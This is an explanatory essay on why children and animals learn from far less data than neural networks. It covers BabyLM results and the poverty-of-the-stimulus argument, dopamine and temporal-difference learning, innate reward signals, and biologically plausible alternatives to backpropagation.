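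Another objection is that EMPA was not a deep network, and differed from the networks in how it updated its beliefs, explored and planned, as well as in its prior. Versions with weaker exploration or planning did worse. The experiment therefore shows that strong priors combined with these methods are enough to learn these games at human speed, but not that a deep network with the same priors would learn as fast, or that the lack of those priors was the only reason the networks were slow. Deep networks that plan with a learned world model have since needed much less play than the ones EMPA was compared with, so some of EMPA's advantage probably came from planning.

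A closer comparison would give a deep network the same list of objects and let it practise on thousands of other games written in the same language before trying the 90. If it then learned each new game in minutes, the priors would account for most of EMPA's speed, but if it still needed hours, the more likely cause would be how EMPA forms and tests explanations.

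## How children and language models learn language from limited data

Linguists claimed that fast learning needs strong priors before AI researchers did. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar as reliably as they do unless they were born with part of it. Researchers can now test this fairly directly by training a language model on roughly as many words as a child hears and measuring how much grammar it learns.

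### The poverty of the stimulus

In English, *The dog is hungry* becomes the question *Is the dog hungry?* A child who hears many such pairs could conclude either that the first auxiliary (a verb such as *is* or *can*) moves to the front or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The two rules give different results only for more complicated sentences, such as *The dog that is barking is hungry*. Moving the first auxiliary produces *Is the dog that barking is hungry?*, which is wrong.

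Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. A learner has to pick the correct rule from a set of possible rules.
2. The speech a child hears is limited, noisy and sometimes misleading, and is consistent with many of those rules.
3. Children still reliably arrive at the correct one.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this.
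5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

Sentences that directly distinguish the two question rules are rare. Earlier researchers estimated that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in their corpus. But children may also learn from indirect evidence, such as other sentences in which *the dog that is barking* behaves as a single unit. The argument's last step is weaker still, because even if children need a bias, it could be a general preference for nested structure that also helps with other tasks, such as planning.

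A language model also has priors, but nobody has built grammar into them. If a model learned these rules as well as a child does from the same amount of language, the fourth step would no longer be convincing. We would learn much less from a failure, because most of what a child sees and does is missing from the text a model is trained on.

### A competition with a word limit

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train the best language model they can on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million for the Strict track. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. Other tracks have added images,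 a teacher model for the trained model to interact with and, in 2026, Dutch and Chinese.

The organisers supply a corpus, though since the second year entrants have been free to assemble their own. Just over half of the first corpus was transcribed speech, mostly film subtitles, and only 5% was speech addressed to children. By the third year, speech addressed to children had risen to 29% of the corpus, and the rest was mainly children's stories, subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia.

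The BabyLM Challenge at first set no limit on how many times a model could go through its training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new cap of ten passes. The organisers introduced it because they considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and because they had noticed that extra passes raised scores, which favoured teams with more computers.

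The main test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical respect, such as *Mary likes her bike* and *Mary like her bike*. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a human baseline of about 90%. It comes from 20 paid adults who judged 335 pairs each. Their pooled answers were right 96% of the time.

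### How close the models get

GPT-BERT, which Charpentier and Samuel (2024) describe in *GPT or BERT*, has the best BLiMP scores, with 81.2% after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million. If a model judged some pairs reliably and chose at random on the rest, a score of 81% would mean that it judged 62% of all pairs reliably, compared with 80% for a person who scored 90%.

GPT-BERT got these scores before entries were limited to ten passes through their training text. Its smaller version trained for 7,812 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or roughly 1,000 passes. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading Strict-Small entries from September 2026, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports a recent result for 100 million words.

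| Training text | Passes | Model | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | About 1,000 | GPT-BERT | 81% |
| 10 million words | At most 10 | Ten leading entries of 2026 | 67–73% |
| 100 million words | Over 200 | GPT-BERT | 86% |
| 100 million words | 10 | *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* | 78% |
| – | – | Individual adults | About 90% |

The models also differ in design, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. Still, the scores people usually quote as evidence that networks can learn grammar from as many words as a child hears come from a model that read those words about a thousand times. Repetition may also explain why Bazin and colleagues give GPT-BERT's score at 10 million words as 0.81 in their text but 0.71 in a table.

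BLiMP is also a narrow test. The 2023 winners scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. But when GPT-BERT was prompted to write about Brazil, it wrongly listed the Maya among the country's indigenous peoples. The ten entries in 2026 scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%.

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in any text, whereas the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns rare ones. Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, which has 4,500 minimal pairs for four classic cases. They trained models on corpora of 10 to 100 million words. The corpora of up to 50 million words were about three-quarters transcribed speech, and the researchers also made versions of these with the direct evidence removed. The table gives results for the 10-million-word corpus without that evidence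 and for the full 100-million-word corpus. Its third column is for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word only from the four before it and so cannot represent a clause.

| Case | Sentence to reject | 5-gram model, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | *Is the dog that barking is hungry?* | 61% | 56% | 52% | 38% before about 4½, 80% after |
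| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot move out of) | *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* | 58% | 68% | 82% | 55–67% at about 3, 78–93% at 4 to 5 |
| Binding (what *himself* can refer to) | *The boy said the girl likes himself* | 45% | 53% | 73% | 58% at 4, 89% at 6 |
| *Wanna* | *Who do you wanna laugh?* | 77% | 78% | 92% | No scores by age |

The transformer averaged 64% at 10 million words, or 65% in the version of the results that Bazin and colleagues quote. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical structure from indirect evidence alone, because all four scores were reliably above 50%. This is doubtful for two of the four, because the 5-gram model, which doesn't represent hierarchical structure, equals the transformer on *wanna* and beats it on questions. The island scores are better evidence, as are the binding scores once the transformer is trained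 on more text.

The models' accuracy on question formation stayed close to chance and did not improve with more text. In an earlier experiment, a transformer trained on nearly 10 million words of conversation with children moved the correct auxiliary only 26% of the time. Children clearly improved between the ages of three and six, although a score of 50% does not mean guessing for them, because their tasks involved speaking or acting out a sentence. Models can learn the rule from much larger amounts of text. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the benchmark. A general-purpose learner can therefore acquire this grammar, but so far none has done so from what a five-year-old has heard.

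### What helped within the limit

Changes to the training objective have worked best. A masked model fills in hidden words from the context on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next word. GPT-BERT combines the two, with 15 parts masked training to one part next-word prediction, and Charpentier and Samuel found that the mixture did better than either objective alone. The 2025 Strict-Small winner for language tasks used masked training that hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Masked training lets a model learn more from each sentence, but it uses later words that a child listening to speech would not yet have heard.

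Architecture also affects how well models learn from limited data. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, found that adding parameters eventually led to overfitting on small corpora, much as Kim and colleagues found with 200 million tokens of web text. They instead passed each word through the same block of layers up to 32 times, which adds computation without adding weights. Sixteen repetitions worked best, raising the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 46.2. Letting a GPT-2 model learn how to split words into tokens gave a larger gain, raising its BLiMP score from 74.7% to 78.2% with 100 million words.

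Overall progress has been slow, however. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the ten-pass cap for 2025, and the best version trained on 100 million words averaged 63.0 on the language tests. The best new Strict entry averaged 58.4.

### Easy sentences first, and speech addressed to children

Adults speak to small children in short, simple sentences, so many entrants tried presenting text in order of difficulty, which is called curriculum learning. It was among the most popular approaches in the first challenge and the most popular in the third. Entrants ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical depth, but none of these orders helped consistently. Selecting text by its effect on the model's predictions, or by how uncertain the model was, worked better. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the benefit to grouping examples with similar effects, not to going from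 easy to hard.

The results for child-directed speech are just as mixed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. The two kinds of training text also tied on a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. GPT-BERT scored almost the same on BLiMP whether it was trained only on educational web pages or only on the BabyLM corpus.

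PoSH-Bench seems to be an exception only because of *wanna*, a word that hardly ever occurs in an encyclopedia. Transformers trained on 50 million words averaged 69% with the child-like corpus and 62% with Wikipedia. Without *wanna*, Wikipedia is slightly ahead, at 65% to 64%.

### Whether children and models compute differently

Bazin and colleagues infer from results like these that children and language models are "computationally distinct". They reason that a good model of a child should respond to different kinds of input as a child does. There is evidence that children learning English benefit much more from speech addressed to them than from speech they overhear. The models do about equally well with either kind of text, so they probably learn differently from children.

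The conclusion is plausible, but some of the paper's caveats weaken this argument for it. A transcript leaves out intonation, gestures and whatever the adult is pointing at. If these cues make child-directed speech useful, a child given only the transcript might not benefit either, and the difference between children and models would lie in their input. It is also uncertain how much children need such speech, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn their language.

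Scoring models on minimal pairs also has limitations. A sentence's probability depends mainly on its meaning, and comparing two versions only partly corrects for this. People can also judge a sentence without comparing it to another version. The scores measure only which sentence in each pair the model prefers, so they would miss any effect of child-directed speech on something else.

Repeated training data makes language models look more data-efficient than they are. A child hears most sentences once, so correcting for a model's thousand passes over its data would widen the efficiency gap between them.

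The order in which children and models learn words is better evidence of a difference. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, reports that babies' first words include *mommy*, *hi* and *yum yum*, while models start with frequent words such as *on*, *you* and *his*. Even this does not show that the learning algorithms differ, because a baby can see its mother, while a language model has only the statistics of text to learn from.

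BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, as Bazin and colleagues also conclude. It has not refuted the argument because no model has yet matched people when trained on only as many words as a child hears. In their review of the first challenge, Wilcox (2025) and the other organisers are slightly more positive. They say that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-scale dataset, but not yet by methods a person could plausibly use.

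### Sight and conversation

Frank suggests three compatible explanations for why children learn language so efficiently: they start with some concepts, they connect words to what they see and touch, and they learn through social interaction.

The best-known test of the second is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Given a word and four frames from the child's video, it picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. The child-trained network scored only 35%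 on unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds.

So a general-purpose network can link common nouns to objects from a small sample of one child's experience, with no built-in knowledge of objects or words. However, people had already divided the speech into written words, and the test did not involve grammar. Larger collections now exist, including the BabyView dataset (Long and colleagues, 2024), which has nearly 500 hours of video from multiple children. Models trained on it improved with more footage but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially at visual tasks.

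Training on images has not yet made models better at language itself. No entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024, and the only such model submitted in 2025 scored well below them. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may be part of the reason. But blind children learn language too, so sight may help but isn't necessary.

Social interaction has been tested more fairly. In the 2025 interaction track, a small model wrote endings to stories, and a much larger Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. With less than a million words of this practice, the small model got better at coherent storytelling and at keeping track of objects. But its average on the language tests was 54.4, slightly below the 55.4 of a plain GPT-2 trained on text alone. Another group trained a model to prefer suitable replies in conversations between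 children and adults. Its choice of replies improved, but its grammar scores did not change. Interaction seems to improve how a model uses language more than how it forms sentences. Feedback from Llama also differs from a parent's because it carries some of what Llama learned from trillions of words, far more than any parent has read.

### Giving a network a better start

The remaining explanation is that children start with biases that help them learn language. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of giving a transformer such a bias before or during training on 10 million words. One group of models first learned to predict strings of nested brackets. Another had its attention guided by the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a third concentrated on nearby words early in training, as a child with a short memory might. Guidance from sentence structure gave the largest gains on broad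 grammar tests. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller. Guidance from sentence structure helped with questions and binding, while combining bracket training with the short-memory bias helped with islands. None of these biases closely imitates an innate grammar, if children have one.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network a prior in a more general way. They drew many thousands of artificial languages from a Bayesian model that favours simple languages built from operations such as repetition and nesting. They then adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn a new language of this kind from a few examples. This adjustment was an outer loop, much like evolution, and it changed only where learning started. The network then learned unfamiliar artificial languages from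 small samples about as well as the Bayesian model. But when trained on several million words of speech to children, it predicted English only slightly better than a network with ordinary starting weights.

The most important prior may not be about grammar. Children who have heard little language can still learn a new board game from a short explanation, whereas models trained on a similar amount of text, as Frank points out, show no in-context learning. GPT-BERT showed a faint sign of it, though. Given 20 labelled film reviews, its best version judged new ones correctly about 6 percentage points more often than always giving the more common answer would. The BabyLM organisers considered testing models by prompting alone but decided that in-context learning was too weak at this scale. They cite evidence that the circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, whereas ten passes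 through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens.

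## The brain's built-in rewards and other training signals

Evolution could have shaped both where an animal's learning starts, through a good prior, and what that learning optimizes. Marblestone thinks evolution's main contribution was the many training signals it built into the brain. He told Patel that machine learning has neglected such signals in favour of mathematically simple ones, such as next-token prediction, though he calls this a "personal hunch".

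A training signal can reduce the data needed for learning by giving more informative feedback on each experience, or by drawing an animal towards useful experiences. Patel's example of the second is a hunter who learns to make a spear from an elder's explanation instead of working it out by fighting boars. Someone who finds it rewarding to watch and please elders will get many such lessons.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

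Neuroscientists understand dopamine much better than the brain's other training signals. Certain neurons deep in the brain release this chemical, especially into the striatum, a region that helps select actions. In the standard account, these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The mathematics comes from temporal-difference (TD) learning, a reinforcement learning method.

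TD learning keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward that will follow from a situation s. After each short step, it compares that estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward during the step, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error. The old estimate then moves part of the way towards the new one, at a learning rate α:

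V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a mouse smells an odour, waits a moment and gets a drop of water worth 1. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first trial, nothing changes until the water arrives. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of waiting rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the water falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the start of the wait now produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. This raises the value of the odour to 0.225. On the third trial, the odour produces an error of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.2. The moment before the odour keeps a value of zero, because the mouse can't tell when the odour will come.

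| Prediction error | At the odour | At the start of the wait | At the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Trial 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no water comes | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons behave much like this. Their activity surges when an experience is better than expected, and they fall silent after a disappointment (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*).

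The error's movement from the water to the odour is a form of credit assignment, but it is slow over long delays because value moves back only one step per trial. At 0.3 seconds per step, a person would need nearly 9 million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes proposes that a thought such as "I'm getting lunch" stays active from the bus ride until the first bite, so it can gain value after a single lunch. If so, the speed of reward learning depends heavily on the concepts the learner already has.

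### Challenges to the standard account

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. They trained mice with an odour followed by direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of a real drink, which activates many other parts of the brain. They also stimulated one type of neuron in the striatum, which made dopamine neurons fire a burst and then go quiet. If the activity of the striatal cells represents the value V, the burst and the delayed quiet roughly compute the current value minus the previous one. Mice that had not yet had this training showed the same response, so the circuit seems to be innate. Mesa reports that Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist outside the team, cautioned that the experiment measured changes in facial expression, not choices.

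In a rival model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that precede rewards more often than chance. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in this model signals a causal association rather than a prediction error. The model's memory of earlier events also fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

This matters for sample efficiency because ANCCR learns more from each reward when rewards are rare. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* gives the learning rate per reward as

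α = 1 − (1 − α<sub>0</sub>)<sup>I/dt</sup>

where I is the interval between rewards and dt is the model's time step. With the best-fitting α<sub>0</sub> of 0.00004 and a step of 0.2 seconds, the learning rate is 0.012 for rewards a minute apart and 0.113 for rewards ten minutes apart. A tenth as many rewards would therefore teach the animal about as much in the same total time. An animal that learns from very few rewards may look sample-efficient partly because its rewards were far apart.

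Some recordings also suggest that the time between rewards affects dopamine signals. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran along a virtual hallway to get sugar. Their dopamine rose steadily during the run only when the breaks between runs were short. A temporal-difference (TD) model with a fixed discount factor γ would need an extra assumption to explain this.

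Other experiments favour prediction errors. Qian and colleagues weakened animals' association between a cue and a reward by giving extra rewards. Those that came without warning weakened it more than those that followed a different cue, as the standard account predicts. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation: animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, so rewards after the second cue would help preserve the original association. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses another study that supports prediction errors over the idea that dopamine simply makes a reward seem more valuable. Mesa quotes Naoshige Uchida, the Harvard neuroscientist whose group found the subtraction circuit, as saying that TD learning is only part of how animals learn from reward.

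The dispute is more about the learning rule than Marblestone's hypothesis, since dopamine is an innate training signal in both accounts. There is also evidence that dopamine conveys more than the average reward. AZoLifeSciences' *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025) describes a circuit in the mouse striatum that tracks how much rewards vary, which would distinguish a guaranteed drop of water from an even chance of two drops or none. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports that specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, when the brain associates flavours with nutrients. Marblestone expects dedicated signals of this kind.

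Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines r, the value of a reward.

### How an innate reaction could attach to a learned concept

A genome can make sugar rewarding because the tongue has receptors for it, but shame is harder to explain. Marblestone imagines being embarrassed if LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. No gene can refer to LeCun or to podcasts, and it is impossible to know before birth which neurons will represent them.

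Byrnes's division of the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem offers a solution. The steering subsystem has its own simple senses, such as the superior colliculus, which detects faces and sudden movement without help from the cortex. Concepts develop only in the learning subsystem. Asterisk gives laughter as one of the best-developed examples of how the two might work together:

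1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there are signs of mild danger but no sign of serious trouble, as in tickling or peekaboo.
2. A "Thought Assessor", a predictor in the learning subsystem, receives signals from many neurons and learns to predict when that circuit is about to act.
3. After each correct or incorrect prediction, the Assessor's connections change. Inputs that helped keep their influence, and the others weaken.
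4. Some of those inputs represent concepts the child has learned, so the Assessor begins to respond to a silly voice, and years later to the start of a joke.
5. The Assessor's output goes back to the steering subsystem, which can now produce laughter, and the reward that comes with it, when nobody is tickling the child.

In the card game where sevens beat everything, a child might laugh when a friend's seven beats an ace. The setback is harmless, and laughing at it doesn't require an innate circuit for recognising cards. Shame would work similarly, with an Assessor linking learned ideas about status to a much simpler innate reaction.

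Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of Assessors for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and running away. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, which makes it a value function, the V in temporal difference (TD) learning.

Patel asked Marblestone how this system could generalise. If an innate circuit makes a person flinch at small, dark things that move quickly towards the body, why would the person also react to the words "there's a spider on your back"? Marblestone replied that the predictor receives the concept of a spider as an input, and that the same concept is active in both cases. This explains well how fear spreads, but it depends on a learning subsystem that already forms useful general concepts, and much of what needs explaining is how people form them from so little data.

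### Evidence from animals

Marblestone says Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details". The evidence he cites mostly shows that the parts the theory needs exist in some animals.

Songbirds are the closest match. A young male hears an adult's song, remembers it and practises it thousands of times. By Marblestone's account, dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note is closer to or further from the remembered song, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. A reward can therefore depend on something the bird has learned. But this doesn't show that the brain learned to make the comparison by predicting an innate reaction, as a Thought Assessor would. Thousands of attempts at one song also don't look especially sample-efficient, although the bird needs no teacher to grade them.

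Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which signals to particular compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. This lets a smell become linked separately with food and with harm. It supports the idea that one brain can have many training signals. But it offers little evidence about whether more signals make learning faster, and flies are poor at learning unfamiliar skills.

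Experiments have also begun to show what some of the unusual cell types in the steering subsystem do. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse is with others again. David Anderson's laboratory found another circuit that controls mating by combining social contact with an internal drive. Both studies examine innate social motives, but they concern behaviour more than the speed of learning.

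A 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman is more relevant to the speed of learning. It starts with an innate detector for one object making another move. The cause is usually a hand, so the detector provides labels for learning to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the hands then provide labels for learning where a person is looking. In this model, one crude innate cue replaces many human-provided labels.

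### Prediction, verdicts and curiosity in AI

Pretraining already gives feedback on every token. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2, learning what the token was provides 2.3 bits of information. Reinforcement learning can provide much less. Sutskever told Patel that a model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps before its solution gets a score, and that the usual method then applies that one score to every step. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, and an average of 0.011 bits if one attempt in a thousand succeeds. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* compares this kind of feedback to a teacher whose only comment is "That essay was bad".

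A value function would help by giving a model earlier feedback. Sutskever points out that a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends. Likewise, if a value function indicates after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, the model could immediately learn not to choose it next time. Patel notes that DeepSeek's developers thought it might be hard to estimate value partway through a long chain of reasoning, but Sutskever expects deep learning to be able to do it. He adds that a model can learn the same things without a value function, "just more slowly". Value functions may therefore improve sample efficiency without adding an ability that today's models could not otherwise acquire.

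AI has something like a Thought Assessor. Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, then use its predictions to train a language model. Like a Thought Assessor, the reward model extends a limited set of judgements to new cases, but the original judgements come from people, whereas in Byrnes's model they come from innate circuits.

Marblestone also thinks the cortex may have a more flexible prediction objective. A language model predicts the next token from earlier ones, whereas an area of cortex might predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sight from a sound. It might also predict the body's own reactions. GPT-BERT, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, is a small step towards this, and the combination improved learning from limited text.

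Curiosity is the brain-like signal that AI researchers have explored most. The Transmitter's *Reward system* describes findings that mice seek information for its own sake, and that their brains represent this desire separately from a payout. An engineer can add a similar motive by replacing the reward r with

r + βc

where c is larger for unfamiliar situations and β sets how much novelty counts. DeepMind's Agent57 used two measures of novelty, one for the current attempt and another for the whole of training, and learned how much weight to give them. In 2020 it became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set of Atari games.

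Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, or about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind cut the number of frames about 200-fold. They kept the curiosity rewards and changed other parts of the program, including how it updated its value estimates. Curiosity helped Agent57 find rewards that random play would rarely reach, but most of the later reduction in data came from the other changes.

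Curiosity also needs direction, because a learner that seeks only novelty could spend all its time studying the shapes of clouds. Byrnes suggests that babies avoid this partly because innate circuits draw their attention to faces and voices.

### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever suggests that emotions influence a person's value function in a way that evolution hard-coded. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after a stroke or accident. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

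This closely resembles the case of patient EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985 and Damasio later made famous as "Elliot". A brain tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged the lower and middle part of his frontal cortex. He scored very well on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt and could take hours to choose a restaurant.

Damasio and colleagues later found that patients with similar damage had a normal sweat response to a loud noise but little response to disturbing pictures. Their basic reactions still worked, but the link from complex meanings to those reactions had weakened. This fits Byrnes's model fairly well, but it fits less well with the idea that the patients had lost an innate value function, because the damage was in the cortex.

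These patients also do badly at a card game in which two of the four decks pay well at first but lose money overall. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early, patients did about as well as healthy people. They may have had trouble revising a good first impression. That would be a failure of learning, but a much narrower one than being unable to value anything.

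Patients injured as adults had already learned from their emotions for decades, so damage in infancy is a better test of whether emotions serve as training signals. Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults whose frontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Both had largely normal basic mental abilities but poor social and moral reasoning, whereas patients injured as adults usually still know the rules they fail to follow. Two cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that this part of the brain matters for learning social knowledge and much less for learning in general.

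### Limits of the reward hypothesis

Training signals are better at explaining what people learn than how quickly they learn it. A child's social rewards can explain why the child listens to the rules of a card game and wants to win, but not how the child can learn that sevens beat everything after hearing it only once.

The artificial chicks described earlier show the same limit. With a better reward, they learned to approach an object but not to recognise it against a new background.

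Byrnes doesn't think rewards account for most of the difference in capability. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he instead emphasises the differences in learning, planning and wiring mentioned earlier. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably necessary early in life, but doubts that social instincts are necessary for general intelligence, because people with very different social instincts can be highly intelligent. He also sees a clue in the relative size of the telencephalon, which consists mostly of the learning subsystem. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures are also consistent with Marblestone's view, since social rewards that made more information available would have increased the benefit of a larger cortex.

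Good rewards may also take a lot of work to find. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that evolution needed an enormous amount of trial and error to produce useful reward functions, and that there are no shortcuts. Byrnes replied that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, so the amount it needed is no evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer. He is right, but rewards are still harder to test than many other design choices. A reward that helps a one-year-old explore may only prove useful years later, so an engineer might have to train a system through the equivalent of a childhood to test one change. Copying rewards from animals could avoid much of this search, but Marblestone estimates that even refining and testing Byrnes's theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

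## How the brain decides which synapses to change

Dopamine can signal that an outcome was better or worse than expected, but it reaches large groups of neurons at once, whether or not they contributed to the outcome. *Frozen algorithms* compares this feedback to the marks out of ten a tennis coach might give each serve. The mark doesn't show whether the grip, the toss or the swing needs to change, so the player has to work that out over many serves.

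Backpropagation computes a separate correction for each connection in an artificial network. The brain might use a cruder method, an approximation of backpropagation, or a better one. Only a better method would help explain why people need less data than artificial networks do.

### Backpropagation in a small network

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. In the simplest version, one input neuron for the sight of the river connects to one hidden neuron, which connects to two output neurons, one for the sound and one for the smell. All three weights are 1, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. When the bear sees the river, the input is 1, so the hidden neuron's activity and both predictions are also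 1.

One day the bear smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The targets are now 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation works out the changes as follows:

1. The error at each output is the target minus the prediction. It is 0 − 1 = −1 for sound and 1 − 1 = 0 for smell.
2. The hidden neuron's error is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight leading to that output: (1 × −1) + (1 × 0) = −1.
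3. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the sending neuron's activity times the receiving neuron's error. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from sight to hidden falls by 0.1, the weight from hidden to sound falls by 0.1, and the weight from hidden to smell stays the same.

The next time the bear sees the river, the hidden neuron's activity is 0.9. The expected sound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, an improvement. But the expected smell has also fallen to 0.9, even though that prediction was already correct. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on each weight separately, without allowing for the other changes in the same step. The bear would need more encounters with the river to correct this error.

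### What looks hard for neurons

Step 2 uses the forward weights in reverse. Synapses carry signals in one direction only, so the brain would need separate feedback connections with matching strengths. Whenever the synapse from hidden to sound weakened, the matching feedback synapse would have to weaken by the same amount. Researchers have known about this "weight transport problem" since the 1980s.

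Step 3 combines the hidden neuron's original activity with an error that arrives later. A computer stores the activity and runs the forward and backward passes at separate times, but the cortex has no obvious pause between using its connections and correcting them. Real neurons also respond with a delay, so by the time an error has passed through many layers, the hidden neuron's activity may have changed.

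The error of −1 is also a problem, because a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. It would have to signal negative errors another way, such as by firing less than usual, without disrupting the activity that represents the river.

Objections like these persuaded many researchers that the cortex could not use backpropagation, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested a way around some of them. They proposed that feedback changes neurons' activity and each synapse learns from that change, so the brain doesn't send errors as separate signals. Several of the main candidates are versions of this idea.

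### Feedback that does not start as a mirror

Feedback alignment doesn't require matching weights; it sends errors back through fixed, random connections. If the connection from sound back to hidden had a strength of 0.4, the hidden neuron's error would be −0.4, which has the right sign but is too small. A strength of −0.4 would push the neuron the wrong way. The method can still work in larger networks because learning gradually makes the forward weights more like the feedback weights, which makes the feedback more useful.

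Random feedback is good enough for recognising handwritten digits but not for much harder tasks. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) tested it on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network trained with random feedback classified about 7% of the test images correctly, compared with about 29% for a network of the same design trained with backpropagation.

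Letting the feedback connections learn removes most of this disadvantage. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout, Wilson and colleagues used two local rules that align the forward and feedback weights, and nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a newer method that aligns the weights using spikes. If one neuron drives another more strongly than it is driven in return, the difference shows in the timing of their spikes, and each synapse can adjust using only that timing. This method was still less accurate than backpropagation.

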